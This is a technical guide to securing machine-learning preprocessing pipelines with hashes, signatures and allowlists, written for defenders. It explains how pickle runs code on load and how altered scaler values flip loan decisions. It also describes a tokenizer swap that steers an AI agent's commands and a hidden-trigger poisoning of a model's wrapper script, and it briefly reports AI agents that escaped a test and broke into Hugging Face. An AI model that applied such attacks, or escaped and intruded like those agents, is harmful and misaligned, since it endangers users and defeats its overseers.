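# Securing machine-learning preprocessing pipelines with artifact hashes, class allowlists and signatures from key-management services

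## What a preprocessing pipeline saves and what happens when it is loaded

A preprocessing pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw input, such as a row of a customer table or a paragraph of text, into numbers for a machine-learning model. Most of these steps must first learn something from the training data, such as an average, a list of categories or a vocabulary. A team that deploys a model therefore also saves what the preprocessing steps learned, and a production server typically loads those files when it starts.

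A saved file of this kind is a *preprocessing artifact*. A *release* consists of the artifacts, the model and the description of the expected input that a team means to deploy together. To secure a release, the server should load only files that the team produced, and loading them should only rebuild a scaler or an encoder. The main tools are cryptographic hashes and signatures over the files, a key-management service to hold the signing key, and a class allowlist, which limits the code a file can call. These tools are needed even for files that hold just a few averages and category names, because of the way Python, the language of most machine-learning work, loads such files.

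### A small pipeline and the values it learns

Suppose a lender wants to use two columns, yearly income and employment type, to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The pipeline fills in missing numbers with the mean, scales the numbers, turns categories into columns, and then classifies the applicant. It has the same structure as the pipeline in *Column Transformer with Mixed Types*, a worked example from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library.

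For example, a pipeline might be trained on five applicants, four with incomes of 25, 35, 45 and 55 thousand and one whose income is missing. The imputer, which fills gaps, learns the mean of the known incomes, 40, and uses it for the missing one. The scaler learns the mean and standard deviation of the completed column, 40 and 10, and replaces each income *x* with (*x* − 40) / 10. The encoder learns the three employment types, in the order employed, retired, self-employed. It gives each type a column that holds 1 when the type applies and 0 otherwise. The classifier, here a logistic regression, then learns one weight for each of the four resulting columns.

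In this example, those weights are 0.8 for scaled income and 0.5, −0.2 and −0.3 for the three employment columns, with no constant term. An employed applicant who earns 55 thousand has a scaled income of 1.5 and a score of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.7. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−score), converts this score to a repayment probability of 0.85.

Suppose the server instead computes a new mean and standard deviation from this week's applicants, whose incomes are higher, averaging 70 with the same spread. The same person's scaled income becomes −1.5, the score −0.7 and the probability 0.33, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. The order of the categories also matters. If the server restored the scaler correctly but put "retired" before "employed" in the encoder, the model would apply the weight it learned for retired people to this applicant, giving a probability of 0.73.

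So the classifier's weights are valid only with the 40, the 10 and the category order used in training. In an example from scikit-learn's guide to common pitfalls, a linear regression trained on scaled synthetic data with one feature has a mean squared error of 62.80 on unscaled test data and 0.90 when the already fitted scaler is applied to the test data too. The guide's rule is to fit every transformation on the training data alone, then apply it unchanged to test and production data.

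### The usual artifacts

Some artifacts hold values that a step learned and others hold choices that a person made. The common ones are these:

| Artifact | What it holds | What it does to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Imputer | A fill value for each column, such as a mean or the most frequent category | Replaces missing entries |
| Scaler | A centre and a spread for each column | Puts numbers on a common scale |
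| Encoder | The categories of each column, their order, and a rule for unseen ones | Turns categories into numeric columns |
| Feature selector | The list of columns to keep | Drops the rest |
| Tokenizer | A vocabulary that gives each piece of text an integer, with rules for splitting text | Turns text into a sequence of integers |
| Input schema | Column names, order, types and permitted ranges | Rejects or rearranges input before the other steps |
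| Whole pipeline | All the fitted steps, often with the classifier | Does everything above in one call |

The option in the last row is common in scikit-learn. The library recommends its `Pipeline` class, which chains the steps and the model, because it makes it harder to forget a transformation. Saving the pipeline as one object also helps prevent mismatches between the imputer, scaler, encoder and classifier. A vocabulary or a list of means fits easily into a plain text file, but a pipeline of nested Python objects from several libraries needs a format that can represent almost anything. In Python, that has usually been *pickle*, the language's built-in format for saving objects.

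Pickle is also commonly used to share models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing trained models. In March 2025, about 45% of them contained pickle files, and 21% offered their models in no other format. The survey covers models, not scalers or encoders, so it is only indirect evidence about preprocessing. However, a pipeline saved whole raises the same problem.

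Python's *pickle* documentation explains that a pickle file contains an object's data, which for the lender's scaler is the 40 and the 10, and only the *name* of its class. The class's code comes from whatever version of the library the server has installed. This is why scikit-learn's *Model persistence* guide says to use the same package versions in production as in training. A file from another version may load, but the project does not support this, and the results can differ. Pickle also saves functions by name, which causes problems when a pipeline contains a function from the training script, because the server cannot import it. The cloudpickle package avoids this by saving the function's code in the file.

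### A pickle file is a program

*Deserialization* is the rebuilding of objects in memory from a saved file. For many formats, this means reading values and filling in the objects with them. A pickle file instead contains a list of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python, which Python runs when it loads the file.

According to comments in Python's source code, the machine keeps values on a stack, where instructions add and remove them at the top, and in a memo, a numbered store for values the program will need again. It executes each instruction once, in order, until it reaches a STOP instruction, then returns the value on top of the stack. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. The format has no official specification, as Applegate and Kellas (2026) point out in *PICKLEFUZZER*; the behavior of three implementations in Python's standard distribution defines it.

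A pickle of plain data is as harmless as this sounds. For the pair (1, 2), the documentation for Python's *pickletools*, a module that lists a pickle's instructions, shows six of them: declare the format version, push 1, push 2, combine the two into a tuple, put a copy in the memo, stop. (The command `python -m pickletools` prints such a listing without running the file. The similar `python -m pickle` does run it, which makes it the wrong tool for a file of doubtful origin.)

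The pickle machine rebuilds objects such as scalers with general instructions for importing and calling Python code, because it has no instruction specific to them. GLOBAL and its newer form STACK_GLOBAL import a *callable* (a class or function) by name. REDUCE calls it with arguments from the stack. *Never a dill moment*, an early warning about pickled models that the security firm Trail of Bits published in 2021, singles out importing and calling as the operations that let a pickle run arbitrary Python code outside that machine.

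A class can choose which callable goes into the file by defining a method named `__reduce__`. Python runs this method when it *saves* the object. In its usual form the method returns a callable and a tuple of arguments, and pickle writes both into the file as the recipe for rebuilding the object. Here is a toy version of the lender's scaler:

```python
import pickle

class IncomeScaler:
    def __init__(self, mean, sd):
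        self.mean = mean
        self.sd = sd

    def __reduce__(self):
        return (build_scaler, (self.mean, self.sd))

def build_scaler(mean, sd):
    print("build_scaler is running")
    return IncomeScaler(mean, sd)

saved = pickle.dumps(IncomeScaler(40.0, 10.0))
scaler = pickle.loads(saved)
print("the application has its scaler:", scaler.mean)
```

The program prints "build_scaler is running" first and the line about the application second. Leaving out the bookkeeping instructions, the machine does the following during `pickle.loads`:

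| Instruction | Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two string instructions | Push the names of the module and the function | `"__main__"`, `"build_scaler"` |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Take both names, import the module, push the function | `build_scaler` |
| Two number instructions | Push the arguments | `build_scaler`, 40.0, 10.0 |
| TUPLE2 | Combine the top two values | `build_scaler`, (40.0, 10.0) |
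| REDUCE | Take the function and its arguments, call it, push what it returns | the new scaler |
| STOP | Hand the top of the stack to the application | empty |

After REDUCE, the machine also stores the new scaler in the memo, so a later instruction can refer to the same object without building it again.

Pickle calls the function at REDUCE, and the application receives the object at STOP. Any check the application makes on the object, such as whether it is an `IncomeScaler` with a positive standard deviation, therefore comes after the function has run. A check in the class's constructor is no better. In the toy example `build_scaler` calls the constructor, but by default pickle creates an empty instance and copies the saved attributes into it, usually without running `__init__`.

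The pickle file specifies which functions run when it is loaded. Loading doesn't call the class's own `__reduce__` method, so whoever writes the file can name a different function. Python's documentation gives an example of a short hand-written pickle that makes the operating system's shell print a greeting. Unless the application uses a restricted loader, which refuses callables outside an allowlist, Python imports any class or function that the file names. Trail of Bits notes that the import alone can be harmful, because importing a module runs its top-level code. The loaded object can still look normal. When the firm added a print command to a pickled list, loading the file ran the command and then returned the original list.

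Up to Python 2.2, REDUCE accepted a function only if a programmer had registered it or marked it as safe for unpickling. Version 2.3 dropped those checks because, according to source comments in Android's copy of the code, nobody had done enough security analysis to justify a promise of safety. The current documentation tells users to unpickle only data they trust.

Switching to another pickle-based library or changing the file extension does not remove the risk. Many scikit-learn users save pipelines with joblib, which uses pickle but stores large numerical arrays efficiently and lets several server processes share one copy of them in memory. According to joblib's *Serialization and memory-mapped loading* guide, loading a file from an untrusted source is equivalent to running untrusted code, and the project will not try to restrict what a file can do because it considers such restrictions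 fragile. Compressed joblib files can also run code once the loader has unpacked them, as can cloudpickle files. Formats that hold only data, such as JSON, have no instruction for calling a function.

### Checking the bytes before loading them

The time to decide whether to trust a pickle-based file is before it is loaded, while it is still only bytes on a disk. Cryptography offers three ways to check those bytes, which differ in what they prove and in who has to keep a secret.

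A **cryptographic hash function** turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value called a *digest*. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing the scaler's 40 to 41 gives an entirely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A matching digest therefore proves, for practical purposes, that the file is identical to the one used to compute the expected digest. However, computing a digest requires no secret, so an attacker who can replace both the scaler file and the stored digest can compute a new digest that passes the check.

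A **message authentication code** (MAC) closes that gap by mixing a secret key into the computation. The resulting tag proves that someone with the key produced it for exactly these bytes. The standard way to build a MAC from a hash function is HMAC, and Python's documentation suggests the `hmac` module for detecting tampering with a pickle. However, creating and checking a tag require the same key. If forty servers can check the lender's scaler, any of them can also produce a valid tag for a false one, and a break-in at any of them exposes the key.

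A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot make a new one. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. Only the signer has to keep a secret, but the servers must make sure that the public key they hold belongs to the signer. An attacker who replaced it with their own public key could sign files that the servers would accept.

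None of the three shows whether the file's contents are correct. If an attacker alters the scaler on the training machine before the team signs it, the signature will still be valid.

With signing, one private key needs protection instead of many files. A **key-management service** (KMS) protects such keys by holding them and performing cryptographic operations with them for authorized callers. A release program can send the KMS a file's digest and receive a signature, so the private key doesn't have to leave the service.

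## Who can tamper with an artifact, where, and to what effect

A key-management service can protect the signing key, but the artifacts must move between systems. A training job produces the lender's scaler, and a build system packages it and puts it in an artifact store. It then crosses a network to the server that makes the loan decisions. At each of these points, some person or program can write to the file.

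An attacker who can modify a pickle file can add code that runs when the file is loaded, with the server's permissions. That can give the attacker customer records, passwords for other systems or control of the machine. The attacker can instead change only a stored number or word, so that the pipeline prepares its input differently and the model makes different decisions. This altered file has the same structure as the genuine one, so a loader that checks only structure will accept it.

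### From the training job to the server

The training job creates the artifact, so whoever controls the job controls the artifact's contents from the start. This includes the people who can edit the training script, the account that runs it and the publishers of every library it imports. An attacker here doesn't have to forge anything, because the team will hash and sign the altered scaler as its own. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes code hidden in the training infrastructure that monitors the last three passes over the training data and ranks the model's weights by how sensitive the model is to each. The code records the positions of the most sensitive weights before the job saves the model, so the attacker can later ruin the deployed model just by flipping the signs of those weights. Tampering with a scaler takes no such preparation, since a scaler holds just two numbers per column.

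The build system tests, converts and packages what the job produced, and often requests the signatures too. Anyone who can change its scripts can therefore obtain valid signatures for altered files. They can also package genuine files that don't belong together, such as last year's encoder with this year's model. Conversion between formats is a weak point because the output is supposed to differ from the input, so comparing their digests cannot reveal tampering. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* describes how security researchers found a way to hijack models through a Hugging Face tool that converted PyTorch models to Safetensors, a format designed to be safe to load.

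Any account with write permission to a company's own artifact store can replace a file for all the servers at once, or restore an old release whose signature is still valid. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, treat insiders with access to model versions and deployment settings as a separate class of attacker. They recommend measures such as signing and sandboxing against outsiders who tamper with artifacts and tokenizers. For insiders, they list separation of duties, approval workflows, audit logs and key management. These additional controls make sense because an insider with permission to sign can give a malicious file a valid signature.

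Outsiders can get into a store too. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and gained write access to source control. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company's later report, as summarized in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, adds that published container images and packages matched their expected digests. A company can make that comparison only if it recorded the digests before the break-in.

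On a public hub, anyone can open an account and publish files. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study*, assume an attacker who has only an ordinary account and disguises a malicious model as a genuine one. Attackers can also take over a name that people already trust. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, describe two ways: using a leaked access token to get into a reputable account, and registering a name that a respected organization has abandoned. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains the second method. After an author deletes their account, and the model with it, the attacker registers the freed account name and uploads a harmful model with the same title. Any program that still downloads the model by name gets the attacker's file.

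Someone on the network between the store and the server has a similar opportunity, which Casey and colleagues include in their threat model as a man-in-the-middle attack. An encrypted connection prevents most such attacks, but many companies download through their own mirror, cache or proxy, where the encrypted connection to the store ends. Whoever administers that machine can substitute a file before passing it on.

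Finally, the artifact sits on the serving host, often in a cache directory that several programs share. NVIDIA points out that tokenizers are plain text files, which an attacker with sufficient privileges can edit without special tools, and that the software often loads them from this cache without the user noticing. If the attacker controls a program with fewer permissions than the model server, a pickle file in the shared cache lets them run code with the server's permissions. A changed file also survives a restart and can keep working after the team has closed the original way in.

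### Changing a decision without running code

Suppose the lender uses a simpler model with two inputs, yearly income and debt ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments). The scaler works as before, with *z*(*x*) = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation for each input *x*, and the model computes

score = *z*(income) − 1.5 × *z*(debt ratio).

The lender approves every applicant with a score above 0, which corresponds to a repayment probability above 0.5. The stored means are 50,000 for income and 0.30 for the debt ratio, and the standard deviations are 20,000 and 0.10. An applicant earns 40,000 and has a debt ratio of 0.45. An attacker changes one number in the scaler, the mean of the debt ratio, from 0.30 to 0.50:

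| | Genuine scaler | Altered scaler |
|---|---|---|
| Stored mean of debt ratio | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| *z*(income) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| *z*(debt ratio) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Score | −0.5 − 2.25 = −2.75 | −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25 |
| Repayment probability | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The applicant's debts now look lower than average instead of much higher. Moving the mean by 0.20 raises every applicant's score by 1.5 × 0.20 / 0.10 = 3.

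Multiplying out the formula shows that the attacker has in effect added 3 to the model's constant term. The debt ratio *d* contributes −15*d* + 4.5 to the score with the genuine scaler and −15*d* + 7.5 with the altered one. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) notes more generally that when a model's first layer is linear, one can treat the scaling as part of the learned weights. So if the lender signs the classifier but not the scaler, an attacker can still change the classifier's behavior by editing the scaler.

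An edit this large would probably attract attention. If the two inputs are independent and normally distributed with the stored means and standard deviations, it raises the lender's approval rate from 50% to about 95%. But an attacker who wants one particular loan may need a much smaller edit. For an applicant with a score of −0.2, changing the mean from 0.30 to 0.314 is enough. This raises the overall approval rate only to about 55%, which the lender could easily attribute to a better month of applications.

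A changed imputer is harder to notice. Suppose the imputer replaces a missing debt ratio with 0.30, the training mean, and the attacker changes this fill value to 0.10. The change doesn't affect applicants with complete records. For an applicant who earns 40,000 and whose debt ratio is missing, *z*(debt ratio) goes from 0 to −2 and the score from −0.5 to 2.5, which raises the repayment probability from 0.38 to 0.92. An applicant with no income and a missing debt ratio would score 0.5 and still get a loan.

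If 2% of records lack a debt ratio, the approval rate rises from 50% to about 51%. A test set of complete records gives exactly the same results as before. If the application form accepts a blank, people who know about the change can use it by leaving the field empty, as the applicant with the debt ratio of 0.45 does.

A team that finds a wrong value still has to work out how it got there. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* lists two explanations for a changed tokenizer: an accident, such as a bug or a wrong setting, and a deliberate attack. Either can make the same text take two or three times as many tokens (the pieces into which a tokenizer splits text), which makes the system slower and more expensive to run. Similarly, a mean of 0.50 in the lender's scaler could come from an attacker or from a colleague who fitted the scaler to the wrong table.

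### How often attackers plant code

Most of the evidence about real attacks concerns code in shared models. Zhao and colleagues built MalHug, a tool that extracts the code from model files and from the scripts that load datasets. It traces whether data in that code reaches dangerous operations, such as running a system command, and compares the code with known malicious patterns. They ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. Some opened a remote command line for the attacker, and others stole passwords from browsers or collected information about the machine.

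That is about one model in 7,700. The true rate could be higher, because MalHug's count includes only what it can detect, and it concentrates on pickle-based files and one kind of Keras file. The average is also a poor guide to the risk for a particular team. An attacker who targets the lender will attack the lender's own store, which no survey of a public hub covers.

The security company Protect AI reports a much larger number. It scans Hugging Face with a *model scanner*, a tool that inspects saved files for signs of malicious content. According to its *4M Models Scanned*, by 1 April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models has its own repository, the scanner flagged 3.7% of repositories, nearly 300 times MalHug's rate.

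The difference comes mainly from what the two projects count. Protect AI's scanner flags anything that could execute code on loading, whatever its purpose, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless. Many of the 51,700 models may use a risky feature for an ordinary reason. The figure therefore measures how many models *could* hide an attack, and it would be wrong to quote it as a count of malicious models. It is also weak evidence about older preprocessing files, because the company added its joblib detector only after October 2024.

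*DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). Kellas and colleagues reported a much higher share, 45%, for March 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because their survey did not single out newly created repositories. Hugging Face's own scans returned results for 8,859 of the files in *DITTO*, labeling 5,840 safe, 2,998 caution and 21 unsafe. A team that downloads a popular pickle file therefore has about a one in three chance of getting a "caution" label and having to decide for itself what that means. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which detects malicious models by what they do when they run, reports four new samples of real malware. Its researchers passed them on to Hugging Face.

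### Attacks on values: demonstrations but no known cases

The credit examples above are arithmetically possible, but there appears to be no public report of a real attack that altered a scaler or an encoder.

This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. MalHug and Protect AI's scanner look for code, and neither is designed to flag a debt mean of 0.50. A company's own scaler is also rarely public, so outside researchers usually can't examine it. An attacker who can run code on the server may have little interest in subtler methods, but a dishonest applicant or employee might prefer one that leaves no malware behind.

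The closest demonstration involves tokenizers. A language model produces integers, and the tokenizer's vocabulary turns each one into a piece of text. The security company HiddenLayer showed that replacing one string in this vocabulary lets an attacker control what the system writes, including the commands and web addresses that an AI agent passes to other programs. The attacker does not change the weights or need to know how the model works. The attack worked on models in Safetensors, ONNX and GGUF, which people often choose because they are safer than pickle. These formats do not prevent this attack because the altered vocabulary is valid data.

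Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, measured a related attack on a larger scale. Their attacker republishes a genuine model with its weights unchanged but alters two accompanying files: a wrapper script that prepares the prompt and formats the answer, and a metadata file that holds the wrapper's settings. The attacker hides a marker phrase in the wrapper and stores an HMAC of the phrase and a SHA-256 digest of the wrapper in the metadata. When the system runs, the wrapper recomputes both values and changes the model's answer only if both match. Someone who inspects just one file sees little that looks suspicious.

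The researchers tested this on fifteen language and vision-language models, in 75 combinations of model and test condition. For safety, the altered wrapper did something harmless, such as adding a visible banner to the answer. They gave detailed results for five of the models and tried four defenses on each, one at a time:

| Defense | Share of answers in which the change still came through |
|---|---|
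| None | 0.91–1.00 |
| Inspecting the metadata | 0.73–0.80 |
| Scanning the wrapper | 0.71–0.78 |
| Flagging suspicious prompts and output | 0.68–0.76 |
| Signing the model but not the wrapper or metadata | 0.75–0.82 |

The last row is the most relevant to a preprocessing pipeline. A signature that leaves out the wrapper has no obvious way to stop an altered wrapper, so the drop probably has more to do with how the tests displayed and parsed the answers than with any protection from signing. Arif and colleagues attribute values below 1.00 to such effects and to filtering by the defenses. They argue that a signature that also covers the wrapper and metadata blocks the attack, because any edit to either file makes the signature invalid.

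Ordinary quality checks would have missed most of this. With the altered wrapper, accuracy fell from 0.913 to 0.908 on a standard sentiment classification test and rose slightly on a news classification test. The extra checks slowed the systems by less than 0.5% on average.

The HMAC needs a secret key in the victim's settings when the wrapper runs, and an attacker who can only publish files has no obvious way to put it there. But the attacker could do without the key. In the same experiments, a wrapper with a simple trigger of its own also changed the answers, though it was easier to detect. The success rates don't carry over to the lender's pipeline, because a scaler, unlike a wrapper, contains no code. In both cases, though, signatures protect only the files they cover.

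### Which controls stop which threats

The table below compares five controls: a data-only format, a hash check, a signature check, an allowlist and isolation. It assumes that the attacker can't replace the public key and, unless the row says otherwise, can't change the expected digests. *Isolation* means loading the file in a process with few permissions, no passwords and no network access, where malicious code can still run but can't reach much.

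"Stops" is accurate only if the control works, and controls sometimes fail. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unknown flaws that let an attacker run code through model-loading tools with security-oriented settings, including the "safe mode" of the Keras library. They conclude that a data-based format such as JSON doesn't guarantee safety when the loader uses it to rebuild complete model objects. Allowlists are rated "stops most" because an attacker may find a harmful use for a callable the list permits.

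None of the five controls catches a value that someone changed before the team hashed and signed the release. To guard against such changes, the lender has to limit who can change the training job and check the values, for instance by asking for an explanation when the debt mean jumps from 0.30 to 0.50 between releases.

| Threat | Data-only format | Hash | Signature | Allowlist | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
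| Code added before signing | Stops | Misses | Misses | Stops most | Limits damage |
| Code added after signing | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops most | Limits damage |
| Values changed before signing | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Values changed after signing | Misses | Stops | Stops | Misses | Misses |
| Values changed after signing, and the expected digest replaced to match | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses |
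| Old release put back | Misses | Stops if the server expects the current digests | Misses unless the server also checks the version | Misses | Misses |
| Malicious code under a publisher's abandoned name | Stops | Stops if the user recorded the original digest | Stops if the user insists on the original signer | Stops most | Limits damage |
| Wrapper script altered beside an unchanged model | Misses | Stops if it covers the wrapper | Stops if it covers the wrapper | Misses | Limits damage, but altered answers still get through |

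## Choosing a storage format for each artifact

A data-only format keeps planted code from running even when the team signs the altered file, so the team should choose the format before it sets up hashes and signatures. It can choose a format for each artifact separately. The lender's scaler, for example, doesn't need a format that can also store functions.

Three questions settle the choice. The team stops at the first "yes" and uses pickle only if every answer is "no".

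1. Can plain numbers and text hold the artifact? If so, save it as JSON, or as safetensors if it consists of large arrays.
2. Can a fixed set of operators, such as subtraction and division, express it? If so, convert it to ONNX.
3. Can a format that lists its types before loading hold it? If so, use skops.

The scikit-learn guide recommends formats in a similar order: ONNX for people who only need predictions, skops for people who need the Python object but have security concerns about its source, and pickle-based formats only for people who trust the source absolutely. It doesn't cover hand-written JSON, which is rarely practical for a whole model but works well for a scaler, an encoder or a vocabulary.

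### What each format keeps and loses

| Format | What it can hold | What can run on loading | What is lost | Same library versions as in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON parameters | Numbers, text and lists | A JSON parser, then the team's own code | Anything the team doesn't write out, including the fitted Python object | Not needed |
| safetensors | Numeric arrays with text labels | A parser | The steps and their logic | Not needed |
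| XGBoost's JSON | Trees, the training objective and some settings | XGBoost's own loader | Custom objective and metric functions, most training settings | Not needed; later versions can read it |
| ONNX | A graph of predefined operators with their numbers | The ONNX runtime | The Python object, further training in scikit-learn, steps without a converter | Not needed |
| skops | Most scikit-learn objects | Code for types that skops or the user trusts | Custom functions, some compiled types | Needed |
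| pickle, joblib | Almost any Python object | Any callable the file names | Very little, though custom functions may need cloudpickle | Needed |

A JSON file of parameters contains no preprocessing steps, so the server needs code from elsewhere to use it. Digregorio and colleagues call such formats "non-self-contained" and point out that they move the trust problem to the missing code. That is an advantage if the code comes from the team's own reviewed repository, but the original risk returns if it comes from an unknown download.

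JSON is slow and bulky for large arrays. A safetensors file has a short JSON header with the name, type, shape and position of each array, followed by the raw numbers. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* says the file can also carry labels, but only as pairs of text strings. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a 100 MB header limit, which stops a malformed file from exhausting the server's memory.

An ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file describes a computation as a graph of operators, and the code for those operators is in the runtime rather than the file. ONNX's *Convert a pipeline* includes an example with every kind of step in the lender's pipeline. A server can run the converted file without Python. scikit-learn rates ONNX the most secure of its options but still recommends a sandbox, because a graph can represent arbitrary computations and a hostile one could attack the server's memory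 or processor.

The main limit of ONNX is that its converter doesn't support every pipeline step. For example, ONNX's *Supported scikit-learn Models* marks AdaBoostClassifier as supported, but not the preprocessing step AdditiveChi2Sampler. The converter also supports few steps from other libraries.

Loading a skops file returns the original Python object. Before loading, the user calls a function that lists every type in the file that skops doesn't trust by default, then tells the loader which of those to accept. For a parameter search around an XGBoost classifier, the list has three names. This step protects the user only if someone reads the list before accepting it, so version 0.10 removed an option to trust everything. Researchers have since found flaws in the check itself.

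XGBoost is a library that makes predictions from many decision trees. Its JSON format matters for preprocessing because, since version 3.1, the model file also stores the training table's categories. According to XGBoost's *Introduction to Model IO*, the file stores text categories as character codes, so "retired" appears as 114, 101, 116, 105, 114, 101, 100, and a reviewer is unlikely to notice a swapped name. XGBoost's documentation also warns users to load only JSON files that XGBoost produced, because others can cause crashes and undefined behavior. An attacker can therefore exploit a bug in the program that reads a file even if the file contains no code.

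If an artifact can only be stored as a pickle, the team should record the versions of Python and all the libraries in a separate text file. The scikit-learn documentation also recommends keeping the training code, a reference to a fixed copy of the training data, and the cross-validation score, so that someone can rebuild the model and check it. scikit-learn warns when it loads an estimator saved by a different version, and a server can turn this warning into an error. But the warning comes during loading, when malicious code may already have run. If the versions are in a separate file, the server can check them first and reject a mismatched pickle without loading it.

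A release can also contain a pickle even when its other files use safer formats. MLflow, a platform for tracking and packaging models, can save a scikit-learn pipeline with skops, but it still uses pickle for SHAP explainers, which explain individual predictions. A team that wants to stop loading pickles has to check every file in the release.

### Moving the lender's pipeline to JSON

The lender's imputer, scaler and encoder pass the first question. This script fits them on the five applicants and exports what they learned:

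```python
import json
import numpy as np
from sklearn.impute import SimpleImputer
from sklearn.preprocessing import OneHotEncoder, StandardScaler

income = np.array([[25.0], [35.0], [45.0], [55.0], [np.nan]])
jobs = np.array([["employed"], ["retired"], ["self-employed"],
                 ["employed"], ["retired"]])

imputer = SimpleImputer(strategy="mean").fit(income)
scaler = StandardScaler().fit(imputer.transform(income))
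encoder = OneHotEncoder(handle_unknown="ignore",
                        sparse_output=False).fit(jobs)

values = {
    "fill": float(imputer.statistics_[0]),
    "mean": float(scaler.mean_[0]),
    "scale": float(scaler.scale_[0]),
    "categories": encoder.categories_[0].tolist(),
}
with open("preprocessing.json", "w", encoding="utf-8") as f:
    json.dump(values, f, allow_nan=False)
```

The file contains the fill value 40, the mean 40, the scale 10 and the three employment types in order. The server rebuilds the three steps with a function from the team's own repository:

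```python
def load_preprocessing(path):
    with open(path, encoding="utf-8") as f:
        v = json.load(f)

    def transform(income, jobs):
        filled = np.where(np.isnan(income), v["fill"], income)
        scaled = (filled - v["mean"]) / v["scale"]
        columns = [[float(job == c) for c in v["categories"]]
                   for job in jobs]
        return np.column_stack([scaled, columns])

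    return transform
```

This function doesn't use scikit-learn, so a new version of the library can't change its results. The team still has to show that it does the same as the original steps:

```python
test_income = np.array([55.0, np.nan, 0.0, 40.1])
test_jobs = np.array(["employed", "retired", "self-employed", "student"])

old = np.hstack([
    scaler.transform(imputer.transform(test_income.reshape(-1, 1))),
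    encoder.transform(test_jobs.reshape(-1, 1)),
])
new = load_preprocessing("preprocessing.json")(test_income, test_jobs)
np.testing.assert_allclose(new, old, rtol=0, atol=1e-9)
```

The last line raises an error if any value differs by more than 10⁻⁹ or if the number of columns differs. Both versions should give these results:

| Income (thousands) | Employment | Scaled income | Employment columns |
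|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | employed | 1.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| missing | retired | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0 | self-employed | −4 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 40.1 | student | 0.01 | 0, 0, 0 |

The four rows include a missing income and an employment type that the encoder never saw in training, because ordinary records might not test how the pipeline handles either case. A real test set should add a few thousand past applications.

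The team should choose the tolerance based on how it affects decisions. The absolute values of the lender's four weights add up to 1.8, so if every column is off by at most 10⁻⁹, the score is off by at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁹. The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so the repayment probability is off by at most 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too small to affect any realistic loan decision. But in some other models, a tiny difference in the input can have a large effect, so the team should also compare the final predictions and count the decisions that change.

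### Common conversion mistakes

The exporter must keep the encoder's categories in the same order as its output columns, so it can store them in a JSON list but not in a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. Integer categories used as keys in a JSON object become strings, so 1 becomes "1" and no longer matches the input.

Some encoders produce fewer columns than they have categories. scikit-learn lets users drop one category per feature, but the dropped category stays in the encoder's category list, and a separate attribute stores its position. If the lender's encoder dropped "employed", the function above would still create a column for it and shift the other two. An encoder can also group rare categories into a shared column, and the exporter has to write out that grouping too.

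**Missing-value markers.** The lender's data marks a missing income with NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number", but scikit-learn's *SimpleImputer* also accepts None, pandas.NA, an ordinary number or text as the marker. If an old table uses −1 for "unknown", a rebuilt imputer that checks only for NaN will treat −1 as an income. The JSON standard has no NaN, but Python's JSON module writes it by default, producing files that stricter parsers reject. Setting `allow_nan=False` in the export script makes Python raise an error instead.

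An imputer can also store NaN as a column's mean. This happens when the column was empty throughout training, and by default the imputer then drops that column from its output. If a rebuilt imputer keeps the column, the model applies the wrong weight to every column after it.

The export script saves the scaler's scale instead of its variance. The scale is normally the square root of the variance, but scikit-learn handles a variance of zero separately. Someone who exports the variance and divides by its square root will divide by zero for any column that was constant in training.

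Recomputing the standard deviation with another tool can also give a different number. scikit-learn divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values, *n*, while some tools divide by *n* − 1. The squared deviations of the lender's five incomes add up to 500, so scikit-learn gets √(500/5) = 10, while dividing by *n* − 1 gives √(500/4) ≈ 11.18. With the second result, the employed applicant who earns 55 thousand would have a scaled income of 1.34 instead of 1.5, and a repayment probability of 0.83 instead of 0.85. Either formula is fine if training and production use the same one.

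Converting a scikit-learn model to ONNX often lowers its numerical precision, because scikit-learn mostly calculates with 64-bit numbers while many ONNX converters use 32-bit numbers. ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* explains that this usually does little harm when the prediction changes smoothly with the input, because the error in the output is at most the input error times the steepest slope. But a decision tree chooses a branch by checking whether a value lies below a threshold, so a rounding error next to the threshold can send the record down another branch and change the prediction abruptly.

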